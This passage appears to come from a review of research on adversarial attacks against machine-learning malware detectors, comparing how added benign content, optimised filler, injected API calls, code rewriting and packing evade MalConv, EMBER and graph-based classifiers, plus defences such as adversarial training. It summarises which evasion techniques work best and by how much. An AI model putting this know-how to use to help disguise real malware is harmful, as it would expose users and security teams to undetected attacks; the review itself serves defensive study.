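Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, also gave their attacker full knowledge. Adding only 500 to 999 bytes of filler got about 99% of malware past the network, though they don't say how many files this figure is based on. In follow-up tests with 223 malicious files, the filler still worked every time after they moved it to another part of the file, and filler computed for one file worked in a different one 75% of the time. They also compared how the files behaved before and after the change and found no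 difference, a check that most studies of this kind omit.

The 99% figure probably overstates how weak MalConv is. The malicious training files came from a public collection that strips the header, while the benign training files still had theirs. The header is the part at the start of a Windows program that describes the rest. A network trained on such data can classify it accurately by whether each file has a header, which has nothing to do with whether the file is harmful.

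In *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) tested how much the training data matters and compared benign content with optimised filler in equal amounts. They used three versions of MalConv trained on datasets of very different sizes. For each version, they took 400 malicious files that it detected and appended random bytes, the opening bytes of harmless files, or optimised filler. Only the optimised filler required knowledge of the network's weights. The table shows the share of files that evaded detection with 10,000 bytes appended.

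| Material added | Network trained on about 8,600 files | Network trained on EMBER (900,000 files) | Network trained on 12.5 million files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opening bytes of harmless files | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Optimised filler | 1% | 33% | 71% |

Benign material had a small effect on the network with the least training data and almost none on the others. Suciu and colleagues think that this network had memorised particular byte sequences from its few benign files, so copies of them made a file look more benign to it. Optimised filler was less effective against this network than against the others. The attack calculated the gradient only once to save time, and they suggest that a single calculation is more informative when the network has learned more about how bytes follow one another. An attack that recalculates the gradient might work better against the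 network with the least training data.

When Suciu and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack of Kolosnjaji and colleagues, none of their files got past the network. One known difference is that Kolosnjaji and colleagues filled the unused space after a short file with zero bytes, whereas the original MalConv uses a special padding value. Suciu and colleagues also noticed that some filler bytes cycled through the same few values without settling. Evasion rates against MalConv therefore depend a good deal on details of the network and the attack, and the rate for a network trained on a few thousand files is weak evidence about the rate for one trained on millions.

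Suciu and colleagues also replaced unused bytes between the parts of a program, which leaves the file's length unchanged. On the network with the most training data, changing about 1,000 of these bytes let 27% of files evade detection, compared with about 20% for the same number of appended bytes. Filler in these gaps falls in the same window as the program's own bytes, and the two can affect the network's output together. Suciu and colleagues did not report running any of the altered files. At most 2 of 400 files that evaded one network also evaded another, so the filler was of little use against a network other than the one it was made for.

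### Why bytes that never run affect the score

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) made the smallest change, in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*. They first measured which bytes MalConv relies on, using a method that divides the network's score among the bytes of the input. The header received more weight than the program's code or data. Some of that weight went to the part of the header kept for compatibility with MS-DOS, which Windows mostly ignores. With full knowledge of the network, they replaced 58 unused bytes there with values optimised to evade detection, and 52 of 60 malicious files went undetected. They did not report running the modified files, and they note that a defender could undo the change by restoring a normal header.

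A person who knew how Windows loads a program would have no reason to look for malicious content in those 58 bytes of the DOS header. But MalConv has no information about which bytes will run, and headers evidently differ enough between malicious and benign training files to help it separate them. Kolosnjaji and colleagues found that a file's first bytes also influence the score much more than later ones. They suggest that this is because files vary in length, so many are too short to have any bytes at the later positions in the network's input.

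MalConv also keeps only each filter's strongest response, which makes the problem worse. A two-megabyte file has about 4,200 windows, and at most 128 of them can influence the score. Kreuk and colleagues compared the responses for one file before and after the change and found that the strongest response had moved from the program to the filler, which they call a distraction.

The 2020 survey by Demetrio and colleagues compared MalConv with a network by Johns and Coull that combines neighbouring responses over five layers, so it retains rough information about location. All the attacks in the survey worked well against MalConv, but only those that moved the program's existing contents to make room for filler worked well against the other network. Demetrio and colleagues suggest location information as the likely reason, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the two networks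 also differ in depth and in how much of a file they read.

### Measured properties

The EMBER classifier has no gradient for an attacker to follow, because the output of its decision trees changes only in jumps, when a measurement crosses a cut-off. Attackers also don't usually have a copy of the classifier they want to evade. GAMMA, the attack described in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2021), gets around both problems by trial and error. It starts with 75 blocks of read-only data from harmless programs, makes several mixtures of them, adds each mixture to a copy of the malicious file and submits the results to the classifier. It keeps the mixtures that score best, recombines them, makes a few random changes and tries again. The score includes a penalty for size, so the search favors small, effective additions.

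GAMMA only adds content, while MAB-Malware can also rewrite instructions. The version in the table placed the material either at the end of the file or in new sections, which are the named blocks that make up a Windows program. It made about 500 submissions per file and received the classifier's score for each. The experiment covered 500 malicious files averaging about 343 kilobytes. Each cell gives the share of files the classifier still detected, followed by the average size of the addition.

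| Where the benign material went | Size penalty | EMBER classifier | MalConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the file | Weak | 28%, 941 KB | 6%, 927 KB |
| New sections | Weak | 14%, 1,227 KB | 4%, 935 KB |
| End of the file | Strong | 52%, 302 KB | 63%, 298 KB |
| New sections | Strong | 57%, 356 KB | 39%, 359 KB |

The attack worked on both classifiers, but the additions were large. The most successful additions against the EMBER classifier were more than three times the size of the average malicious file. Adding new sections lowered that classifier's detection more than adding material at the end of the file, at least under a weak size penalty. Demetrio and colleagues explain that a new section also changes the measurements that describe a program's sections, while material at the end changes fewer of them. Random bytes lowered detection only slightly, so the content of the addition mattered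 as well as its size.

MalConv's figures exaggerate the attack's effect. The 500 files were a random sample of a larger collection, on which MalConv detected only 69% of malware before any attack, at a false positive rate of 3.5%. The EMBER classifier detected 95% at a false positive rate of 3.9%, so its fall from roughly that level to 14% is clearer evidence that the attack worked.

Hiding the classifier's score from the attacker made little difference. In one variant of GAMMA, the attacker saw only whether the verdict was "malicious" or "benign". With about 500 submissions and new sections, the EMBER classifier detected 21% of the files, close to the results with the score. With only 30 submissions, it detected 31%, though the additions were larger. Without a score, the search amounts to adding random mixtures of benign content until one evades detection and then trimming it, and large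 mixtures usually do evade detection.

Demetrio and colleagues did not run the altered files. They argue that the attack can't break a program because the added content never executes and the original contents stay the same. This argument is reasonable, and relying on it saves a lot of time, but it doesn't confirm that the files still work. They also acknowledge that GAMMA can't mislead a classifier that judges what programs do when they run, because the altered program does exactly what it did before.

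They then sent 200 files, altered to evade the EMBER classifier, to VirusTotal. On average, 46.6 of about 70 antivirus products flagged each original file, and 34.5 flagged the altered version. The attacker had no access to these products, so the evasion carried over from one classifier to others. But adding 50 kilobytes of random bytes also reduced the average to 40.8, which accounts for nearly half of the total reduction. One product detected 93.5% of the originals, 85.5% of the files with random bytes and 30.5% of those with GAMMA's additions, so it seems to have responded to the benign content. Another went from 85% to 46% with random bytes and only a little further, to 43.5%, with GAMMA. Perhaps some of its detections depended on an exact match with a known file, which any change would defeat. The two additions also differed in size, so this comparison doesn't show precisely how much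 the benign origin of the material contributed.

In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a detector that checks signatures first, then applies a decision-tree model to EMBER's measurements, and finally runs doubtful files in an emulator and classifies their behaviour. They attacked it with 700 malicious files, adding either sections from harmless programs, as in GAMMA, or at most 1.5 kilobytes at the end of each file. Their attackers ranged from one with no knowledge of the detector to one with copies of its signatures and tree model, and the better-informed attackers evaded it more successfully.

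Three of the four designs that Ponte and colleagues tested save time by passing a file as benign straight away if the tree model gives it a low enough score. Added content that pushes the score that low therefore keeps the file from reaching the behaviour stage, which the content could not have misled. Ponte and colleagues found that this filtering exposes the detector to more attacks. They also found that benign content doesn't always help the attacker, because sections from some third-party programs set off the malware signatures, though sections from Windows 11 never did.

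### Imported function names

GAMMA changes many measurements at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered. A more recent experiment changes only the list of imported functions. This list can suggest what a program is for, since a program that encrypts files imports different functions from one that plays music. Adding a function to the list doesn't make the program use it.

Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*, collected 3,799 Windows programs in six categories: office tools, development tools, multimedia, security tools, administration tools and malware. They trained a detector to assign a program to one of the six based only on which of 2,713 functions it imports. For each malicious file, a second model trained only on harmless software picked the harmless category that the file already resembled most. A neural network, called the generator,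 then chose imports to add so that the detector would assign the file to that category. It could not remove imports. The generator was trained using real programs from the category and a model that imitates the detector.

The attacker in this experiment knew how the detector represents files and had similar training data, but could not see inside the detector. Each of the 20 runs used about 100 malicious test files. The detector recognised 87.5% of them before the attack, and the table shows the average share it recognised after the attack.

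| Imports added | Chosen for each file by the generator | Most common in the target category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

Malicious files in the collection imported 111 functions on average, so 20 more is a modest addition. Random imports had hardly any effect. The most common imports of a harmless category helped the attacker somewhat, and the generator's choices helped much more. When a file evaded the detector after the generator added 20 imports, the detector assigned it to the intended category 99% of the time. This might matter for a security policy that trusts some types of software more than others, although Dautartas and colleagues did not test such a policy.

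With 20 added imports, the share of malware still detected had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across runs, so the generator learned much better choices in some runs than in others. The detector is also a fairly easy target. It was trained on a few thousand programs, uses only imports, and has no false positive rate fixed in advance. A classifier that used EMBER's full set of features would have evidence besides imports.

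Most of the experiment altered only the list of ones and zeros that represents a program's imports. To test the result on actual programs, Dautartas and colleagues added 50 imports to ten malicious files and submitted them to VirusTotal. The average number of products that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71. This fall is larger than GAMMA's, but ten files are very few, and the experiment included no version with random imports for comparison. Adding the imports also meant rebuilding part of each file, which could by itself have stopped some products from flagging it, much as random bytes did in the GAMMA experiment. The original imports should still work, but Dautartas and colleagues do not report running the files to compare their behaviour.

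### Behaviour records

The additions described so far would not change a record of a program's behaviour, because the added material does nothing when the program runs. To mislead a classifier that uses such a record, the malware has to do something extra. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) adds API calls, which are requests that a running program makes to Windows, for instance to open a file or read a setting. It targets neural networks that classify programs by the sequence of calls recorded in a sandbox.

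Tarallo adds calls between those that the malware already makes. The added calls use valid arguments, and Digregorio and colleagues chose them to avoid interfering with the program. Tarallo keeps all the original calls and their data, because deleting or replacing a call could stop the malware from working. It chooses the calls and their positions using the gradient of a neural network, not records of harmless programs. In this report's terms, it is therefore closer to optimised filler than to benign-content addition, except that the added calls are executed.

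The first test altered only the recorded call sequences, 2,708 from one malware collection and 2,000 from another, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. When the added calls could lengthen a sequence by at most 20%, 97% of the sequences in the first collection and 98% in the second passed as benign. This took an average of 27 and 30 added calls, compared with 202 and 252 for an earlier attack by Rosenberg and colleagues. Random calls got about 27% of the sequences past the detector under the same limit, and about 70% when the limit was raised to 70%. They did better here than random bytes or random imports did elsewhere, which suggests that this detector, at least, was sensitive to almost any interruption of the sequences it had learned.

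Altering actual programs was harder. The same malware makes different calls each time it runs, depending on factors such as the state of the network, the timing of parallel tasks and its own attempts to detect a sandbox. Calls that break up a suspicious sequence in one run may end up in the wrong place in the next. To address this, Digregorio and colleagues recorded several runs and calculated the additions from either the longest recording or all of them together. The added calls also had to be to functions that the program already imported, that were safe to repeat and that the sandbox would record, which sometimes left very few to choose from.

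They ran each altered program five times and counted the runs that the detector misjudged. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and additions were limited to 5%, the attack succeeded in 60% of 416 runs using the longest recording and in 87% of 723 runs using all the recordings. The paper's headline rate of up to 99% comes from 73 runs of programs with very few usable calls. Raising the limit to 120% lowered the two rates to 57% and 65%, partly because ordinary variation more easily disrupts a longer series of carefully placed calls.

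To simulate an attacker without access to the detector, Digregorio and colleagues calculated the additions with one network and tested them on another, which also considers the arguments of each call. Between 47% and 63% of runs evaded the second network. But at the recommended false positive rate of 0.1%, it failed to recognise the original malware, so they loosened it until it flagged between 10% and 32.5% of harmless programs, too many for practical use. The experiment shows that additions can carry over from one behaviour detector to another, but it is little evidence of how often they would evade a commercially viable one.

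Digregorio and colleagues checked whether the altered programs still worked more carefully than the other studies did, since they had to run the programs anyway. They took the calls that appeared in every run of the original program, looked for them in the runs of the altered program, and found them in 89% of cases. They regard 89% as a minimum because some of the remaining 11% may reflect normal variation instead of damage.

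### Comparing the additions

In most of these experiments, what was added mattered more than how much. Random bytes had no effect on Suciu and colleagues' networks, and fifty random imports barely affected a detector that twenty well-chosen ones defeated most of the time. The exceptions were the behaviour detector and some of the antivirus products, against which any change was fairly effective.

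It is harder to say how much of the success comes from the benign content itself. Suciu and colleagues provide the only comparison of equal amounts on the same network, in which optimised filler had a success rate of 71%, against 1% for benign content. GAMMA did get malware past MalConv by adding benign content, but it used roughly 50 to 90 times as many bytes and could try hundreds of mixtures and keep the best. A small, unselected sample of benign software seems to disguise malware poorly, while a large or carefully selected one can disguise it well. The selection, however, uses feedback from the classifier, as optimised filler does.

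Adding the 20 most common imports of a harmless category to malware requires knowing only how the detector represents files. In the import experiment, this lowered the share of malware recognised by about 18 percentage points, compared with about 57 for the generator. So resemblance to harmless software accounts for perhaps a third of the generator's effect, and the rest comes from fitting the additions to the particular file and to an imitation of the detector. This is one small study of one representation, and the proportion could be quite different for bytes or for EMBER's measurements.

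The representation also determines how added content affects the malware itself. Unused bytes can take any value, and an extra import needs only a consistent import list, so the malware can stay unchanged. Added calls share the malware's memory and running time and must work in every run. This may be why the success rates in the Tarallo study are lower and less stable for actual programs than for recorded sequences. Monotone classifiers are built to withstand changes like an added import, which can only change a feature from absent to present. They would offer less protection against added bytes, which can lower proportions that the EMBER classifier measures, and against added calls, which can separate two original calls that looked suspicious side by side.

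Content added to change one representation of a program often leaves others unchanged. The sections that GAMMA adds to a file don't appear in a record of API calls, and an extra call made while the program runs may not make the file look more harmless to a classifier that reads it beforehand. Evading a product that checks both the file and its behaviour therefore seems to require both kinds of addition, unless the first check can end the inspection. Ponte and colleagues attacked only the signature and tree-model stages of their detector because they found no stable public tools for attacking the behaviour stage. The existing methods had no published software, depended on a sandbox that its developers had abandoned, or altered only the classifier's input.

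## Experiments that change the malicious content itself

Adding content to malware leaves its original code intact, along with whatever made it look malicious. An attacker can instead alter that code, either by rewriting it in an equivalent form or by packing it so that it stays hidden until the program runs. The same rewriting can defeat one classifier and barely affect another, because classifiers use different features of the code.

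### Equivalent rewriting

Programmers and compilers can express the same computation in many ways. Adding 16 to a number gives the same result as subtracting minus 16. Two independent steps can run in either order, and it doesn't matter which register (a small storage slot in the processor) holds a value. Changes like these alter the program's bytes but not its effect. A classifier that has learned to recognise particular byte sequences may no longer find them, while one that looks only at imported functions receives the same input as before.

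Engineers first developed automatic code rewriting to defend against attacks that hijack a running program by reusing fragments of its code. These attacks are harder if every copy of the program arranges its code differently. *Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2021) uses two such rewriting techniques to attack neural networks that read raw bytes. In-place rewriting swaps instructions for equivalents of the same length, so the file doesn't grow. Displacement moves stretches of code to another part of the file, connects them with jumps, and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect. The attack goes through a program function by function, tries a change, and keeps it only if it moves the network's output towards "benign".

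In a follow-up study, *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) measured how well this works on MalConv. They used 100 malicious files that the network had confidently detected, and set its threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of harmless files. The attacker knew everything about the network. In-place rewriting got 26% of the files past it and displacement got 90% past, averaged over limits of 1%, 3% and 5% on how much a file could grow. Kreuk and colleagues' method of adding optimised filler to the end of the file got 84% past under the same limits.

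In-place rewriting, the only one of the three attacks that added nothing, was by far the weakest. Displacement changes the malicious code, but it also adds do-nothing instructions chosen for their effect on the classifier's score. Its high success rate is therefore not clear evidence that changing malicious content works better than adding something.

An experiment on Linux programs supports the same conclusion. Hrdonka and Jureček (2026), in *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, tested twelve kinds of change against a version of MalConv trained on 882 files. With all twelve available, their generator got 67.74% of 155 malicious files past the network. With only the two that rewrite code, swapping registers and swapping instructions, it got none past, and the network's confidence that the files were malicious barely changed. Most of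 the success came from text typical of harmless programs. When the generator drew its material mainly from such text, the evasion rate was about 67%, compared with 4% for random bytes.

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Hrdonka and Jureček's generator made several rewritten versions of a whole file and kept the best, whereas the *Malware Makeover* attack judged changes one function at a time, which gave it much finer control. A network trained on so few files may also have relied unusually heavily on familiar text, as Suciu and colleagues suspected of their smallest network. Hrdonka and Jureček also describe ADVeRL-ELF, a 2025 tool from another group that inserts instructions that do nothing into the code of Linux malware for small connected devices. It succeeded 59.5% of the time against a type of network used for image recognition, again by adding to the code.

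### Files tuned to one detector and shown to another

If rewriting removes only the patterns that one classifier relies on, a classifier that relies on other patterns should still detect the file. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* with three detectors: MalConv, a decision-tree model using the parts of the EMBER feature set that describe byte frequencies, text and sections, and the fuzzy-hash matcher ssdeep. ssdeep cuts a file into chunks, computes a short fingerprint of each, and compares the result with the fingerprints of known files. An ordinary hash changes completely when one byte changes, but a fuzzy hash stays similar as long as most chunks are the same.

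Salman and colleagues extended the *Malware Makeover* attack to target each of the detectors, using displacement against the first two and in-place rewriting against the matcher. The table covers the 606 malicious and 101 harmless files that the attack could process for all three detectors. The first four result columns give the share of malware detected, and the last gives the share of harmless files flagged by a majority vote of the three detectors.

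| Version of the files | MalConv | Tree model | Fuzzy-hash matcher | Majority vote | Harmless files flagged by the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 73% | 100% | 94% | 1% |
| Tuned against MalConv | 40% | 62% | 97% | 76% | 63% |
| Tuned against the tree model | 89% | 61% | 98% | 95% | 21% |
| Tuned against the matcher | 76% | 66% | 10% | 54% | 43% |

Files tuned to evade one detector were generally much less effective against the others. MalConv caught more of the malware tuned against the tree model than of the originals. The vote always caught more malware than the targeted detector alone, which supports Salman and colleagues' recommendation to combine different kinds of detector.

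When the matcher failed, though, the vote depended on MalConv and the tree model both being right, and only 54% of the original malware had been detected by both. The vote's detection rate fell to exactly that level without the attack having to mislead either model. The matcher's perfect score on the originals is also artificial, because its database contained those files' fingerprints. Against new malware it would have had nothing to match, and the vote would have been weaker from the start.

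Salman and colleagues rewrote harmless files too, making this one of the few experiments to produce both kinds of adversarial example with the same method. On the larger set of 4,329 files that the attack could process when tuned against MalConv, the share of malware that MalConv detected fell from 80% to 38%, and the share of harmless files it flagged rose from 8% to 82%. Correct classifications fell by about 80% for harmless files and about 52% for malicious ones. Harmless files were therefore easier to get misclassified, at least by a network that already flagged 8% of them. An operator who limited false alarms to 0.1% would need a higher threshold, so the attack would have to raise the scores of harmless files further.

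The false alarms in the last column of the table come from this rewriting of harmless files. On ordinary software, the vote flagged only 1 file in 101. The false alarms show how much harm someone could do by deliberately altering harmless programs, and the vote offered little protection against that.

Rewriting can also leave detectable traces. Salman and colleagues trained a classifier to tell rewritten files from originals. It recognised more than 99% of the files rewritten by displacement and wrongly flagged at most about 2% of the originals. They suspect that the do-nothing instructions make displacement detectable. In-place rewriting was harder to spot: the classifier recognised 71% of those files and wrongly flagged 30% of the originals. It recognised all of the 20 files that in-place rewriting had changed most, but did no better than chance on the 20 it had changed least. An attacker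 who rewrites more code to evade several detectors at once may therefore become easier to catch, provided that the defender has examples of the rewriting method to train on.

### Detectors that read code graphs

In-place rewriting has even less effect on a detector that uses control flow graphs. Such a detector usually represents each block of code by how many instructions of each type it contains. Reordering instructions or switching registers doesn't change these counts, though replacing an instruction with an equivalent one may change them slightly. None of these edits changes the arrows between blocks.

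Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Semantics-preserving Reinforcement Learning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection*, tested in-place rewriting and displacement against two graph neural networks, which classify a program by passing information between connected blocks of code. In-place rewriting got 0.25% of malware past one network and 2.32% past the other. Displacement got 1.16% and 6.19% past, and the two methods together got at most 6.58% past. Displacement creates new blocks, but some contain a single jump and others never run, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the new blocks have little effect on the result.

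Zhang and colleagues then attacked the same networks by inserting do-nothing instructions into existing blocks. Inserting them at random got 46% of malware past one network and 72% past the other. When a program trained by trial and error chose the instructions and blocks, every malicious file evaded both networks, although the additions amounted to less than 0.25% of the features. The program favoured a few rare types of instruction that were more common in harmless software than in malware, including one that was about three times as common. The instructions thus worked much like added benign content, even though they were inside the malicious code.

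This attack altered the graph that the network receives and did not produce working files. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents MalGuise, which does produce working files. MalGuise splits blocks of code into several blocks joined by new jumps and adds do-nothing instructions to the new blocks, which changes both the nodes and the arrows of the graph. A search procedure tries sequences of these splits and uses the detector's score to choose among them.

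Ling and colleagues attacked MalConv and two graph detectors. Magic reads control flow graphs, and MalGraph reads both control flow graphs and function call graphs. They trained and tested the detectors on 210,251 Windows programs, and used the 10,000 malicious files in the test set for the attacks. The table gives the evasion rate among the files that each detector had caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The middle rows show the two parts of MalGuise separately.

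| Change to the malware | MalGraph | Magic | MalConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Malware Makeover* attack | 52% | 40% | 40% |
| MalGuise, do-nothing instructions only | 4% | 3% | 80% |
| MalGuise, new jumps only | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| MalGuise, both | 98% | 99% | 97% |

Adding do-nothing instructions alone got most malware past MalConv, which responds to any change in the bytes. These instructions hardly affected the graph detectors, and neither did new jumps alone, but both graph detectors failed almost completely when the attack combined the two. More than 98% of the files that evaded a detector had at most four changed blocks. When the attacker could see only the verdict and not the score, evasion rates against the graph detectors fell by less than two percentage points.

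It is less clear why the two parts need each other. A new block that contains little more than a jump adds almost nothing to the counts, and a few extra instructions in an old block are a minor change to a familiar pattern. A new block with unusual contents and new connections may affect the network's output more. This explanation is an inference, and it has to be reconciled with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who reached 100% without changing any arrows. Their attack could insert instructions into as many as 1,250 blocks at each step, while MalGuise made at most six splits. When Ling and colleagues ran this attack on their own detectors at a 1% false positive rate, it got 25% of malware past Magic and only 2% past MalGraph.

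Different thresholds also explain part of an apparent disagreement between results for the *Malware Makeover* attack. It succeeded at most 6.58% of the time against Zhang and colleagues' networks, which flagged around 5% of harmless files. Against MalGraph and Magic, it succeeded 13% to 16% of the time when they flagged 1% of harmless files, and 40% to 52% when they flagged 0.1%. These are different networks, but the pattern fits the general rule that a higher threshold makes a detector easier to evade.

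Ling and colleagues also checked whether altered malware still worked. They ran each original file twice in a sandbox and compared the Windows API calls it made each time, to measure how much a file's behavior usually varies between runs. An altered file passed if its calls differed from the original's by less than this usual variation. About 92% of a sample of MalGuise files that evaded detection passed, compared with 39% to 51% for the *Malware Makeover* attack. Lucas and colleagues had already found in 2023 that a fault in the rewriting software could change the same bytes twice, which might break some programs. Fixing it did not noticeably lower the attack's success, so evasion doesn't seem to depend on breaking programs. But an evasion rate that includes broken files overstates the danger to users.

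In a test with 1,000 malicious files, MalGuise's evasion rates were 11% for Kaspersky, 32% for ClamAV, 36% for Comodo, 49% for McAfee and 71% for Microsoft Defender ATP. Some of this evasion may reflect sensitivity to any change in a file, which the GAMMA experiment found in several products. Defender ATP includes monotone models, which resist added content, but it isn't clear which part of the product the altered files got past.

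### Packing

Packing hides malicious traits more thoroughly than rewriting because it leaves little of the original code for a static classifier to analyze, often not even the program's list of imported functions. Signatures taken from the original no longer match either.

Packed malware can still be detected from what remains. Besides the unusually random data, a packed file contains the routine that unpacks it, which is recognisable if it comes from a popular tool. If malware in the training data is packed more often than harmless software, a classifier will learn to treat these signs as evidence of malice. Salman and colleagues point out that *Malware Makeover* found that packing a program with a popular tool made detection more likely.

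Ling and colleagues tested three common tools on their 10,000 malicious files. UPX compresses a whole program, VMProtect rewrites selected parts so that they run on a simulated processor, and Enigma combines several concealment methods. At a false positive rate of 1%, none of the tools got more than 3.3% of the malware past MalGraph, Magic or MalConv, and VMProtect got almost nothing past any of them. At a rate of 0.1%, UPX got 40% past Magic, 9% past MalConv and 4% past MalGraph. Enigma got 29% past Magic, 0.2% past MalConv and 12% past MalGraph, and VMProtect got at most 4.3% past any of them.

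The tools used no information about the detectors, so the experiment tested ordinary concealment, not packing designed to evade a particular model. An attacker can also hide a file in less recognisable ways, as the winner of a public evasion contest did by concealing the original malware inside another program. The packing results still show that hiding malicious content isn't enough if the hiding itself looks suspicious. Some legitimate developers also pack their programs to make them smaller or protect them from copying, and a classifier that treats packing as a sign of malware may flag these harmless programs too.

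### Defences against rewriting

One possible defence is to convert every program to a standard form before the detector judges it, so that all equivalent versions look the same. Lucas and colleagues report that this works against in-place rewriting, but the defender has to know which substitutions the attacker used, and the conversion would slow down every scan. It works less well against displacement, because an attacker can fill the gaps with code that is hard to identify as useless without running it. Another defence hides a random part of the code from the network. With 25% hidden, displacement's success rate fell from 86% to 65%, but the network's detection rate for ordinary malware also fell, from 96% to 56% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

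Adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from altered files with their correct labels, has worked better for classifiers that read raw bytes. The main obstacle was time, because the original in-place attack took an average of 4,424 seconds per file. At that rate, one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years of computing. In 2023, Lucas and colleagues cut training to between one and ten days by improving the software, limiting the attack to a few rounds per file and spreading the work over thirteen servers.

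Training on randomly rewritten files lowered displacement's success only from 90% to 78%, while training on files that the attack had optimised lowered it to 13%. Training on files randomly rewritten in place gave no protection. In the best cases, training a network against one attack reduced that attack's success from 90% to 5% for displacement, from 26% to 6% for in-place rewriting, and from 84% to 30% for optimised filler. Training on weak versions of an attack was often enough. For example, networks trained only on files enlarged by 1% also resisted files enlarged by 5%.

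The gains carried over only partly from one attack to another. Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, compared the most robust network from each kind of training. The table shows what share of the same 100 malicious files evaded each network. Displacement and filler could enlarge a file by up to 5%. The last column shows the share of ordinary malware detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

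| Altered files used in training | In-place rewriting | Displacement | Optimised filler | Detection without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| In-place rewriting | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Displacement | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% |
| Optimised filler | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% |
| All three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% |
| Blocks of misleading bytes | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% |

Training on in-place rewriting gave the network almost no protection against filler, but training on displacement helped somewhat. This fits the idea that displacement succeeds partly because of the optimised instructions it inserts. Training on all three attacks also gave only partial protection against unfamiliar changes. When Lucas and colleagues tested the 2023 network trained this way on another set of changes, such as renaming and adding sections, it classified an average of 49% of the altered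 files correctly, compared with 23% for the original network.

The last row of the table is for a method called GreedyBlock, which overwrites blocks of bytes in some files during training with values chosen to mislead the network. The resulting files usually don't run, but they don't need to, because the network only reads them. Training took about 11 days of computing, compared with an estimated 173 for the network trained on all three attacks. The GreedyBlock network was also more robust and lost no accuracy on ordinary files. However, Lucas and colleagues trained 375 versions and picked the most robust one using the same attacks and 100 files that produced the figures in the table, so its results on new files would probably be somewhat worse.

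The 2023 and 2024 experiments tested only networks that read raw bytes, and only on unpacked 32-bit Windows programs, since the rewriting attacks cannot handle packed ones. Adversarial training did less for detectors that read code graphs. After Zhang and colleagues added 500 altered graphs to the training data, the success rate of their strongest attack fell from 100% to 27% against one network and to 86% against the other. After Ling and colleagues retrained their three detectors on files made by MalGuise, MalGuise still got 55% of malware past MalGraph, 83% past Magic and 51% past MalConv.

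Ling and colleagues also tested software that removes useless code and simplifies the graph before classification. It lowered MalGuise's success to 80% against MalGraph, 94% against Magic and 75% against MalConv. Rules written with full knowledge of how MalGuise works caught 68% of its files but wrongly flagged 3% of harmless programs, more than most operators would accept. Fuzzy hashing did worse than in Salman and colleagues' experiment. Even with the original malware in its database, ssdeep missed 53% of MalGuise's files when set to flag 1% of harmless programs, and all of them when set to flag 0.1%.

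## Experiments that test both kinds of change side by side

An evasion rate depends heavily on the test that produced it. When GAMMA's developers attacked the EMBER classifier using only its verdicts, the classifier still detected 21% of the altered malware. *MAB-MALWARE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) ran GAMMA against an EMBER classifier with other malware, again using only verdicts, and GAMMA failed on half of the files. Because results for the same attack can differ this much between papers, comparing one paper's rate for added content with another's rate for rewritten code cannot show which works better. A few studies have applied both kinds of change to the same files, which removes some of these differences.

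### Finding out which change did the work

Song and colleagues' tool, MAB-Malware, can alter a malicious program in eight ways. It can add content from harmless programs at the end of the file or in a new section, fill unused space with random bytes, and give sections names that are common in harmless software. It can also erase the program's digital certificate, debugging information or checksum (a number used to detect file damage), and swap instructions for equivalent ones, much as in-place rewriting does in *Malware Makeover*.

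The tool treats each change, together with the content it adds, as one option with an unknown chance of success. It mostly picks options that have worked before, but it keeps trying little-used ones in case they work better. If a piece of harmless content helps disguise one file, the tool saves it and tries it on others.

When a file evades detection, most automatic attacks give credit to every change made to it. Song and colleagues found that usually only one or two of the changes were necessary. Their tool, MAB-Malware, therefore removes one change at a time, resubmits the file, and discards the change if the file still evades detection. It then tries to replace each remaining change with a smaller one that affects fewer properties of the file. The smallest version that still works is a clue to what the detector relied on.

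| Smallest change that still worked | What the detector probably relied on |
|---|---|
| One byte anywhere in the file | An exact fingerprint of the whole file |
| One byte in the section that holds the code | An exact fingerprint of that section |
| A new section with almost nothing in it | The number of sections |
| One altered character in a section's name | The section's name |
| A large amount of added content | The overall mix of byte values |
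| Rewritten instructions, and nothing smaller | A sequence of instructions |

If rewriting a file's code lets it evade a detector, the detector had not necessarily recognised the malicious instructions. If one extra byte in the code section works just as well, any change to that section would have been enough, and the detector was probably comparing the section's hash with a list.

Song and colleagues tested MAB-Malware on 5,000 malicious Windows programs. More than 80% of VirusTotal's products flagged each program, and each behaved maliciously in a sandbox. MAB-Malware evaded MalConv for 97.72% of the files and the EMBER classifier for 74.4%, compared with 63.6% and 50.0% for GAMMA. Adding content at the end of the file was the most important change against both classifiers, and changes of a few bytes had almost no effect. Song and colleagues conclude that the added content worked by shifting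 the mix of byte values.

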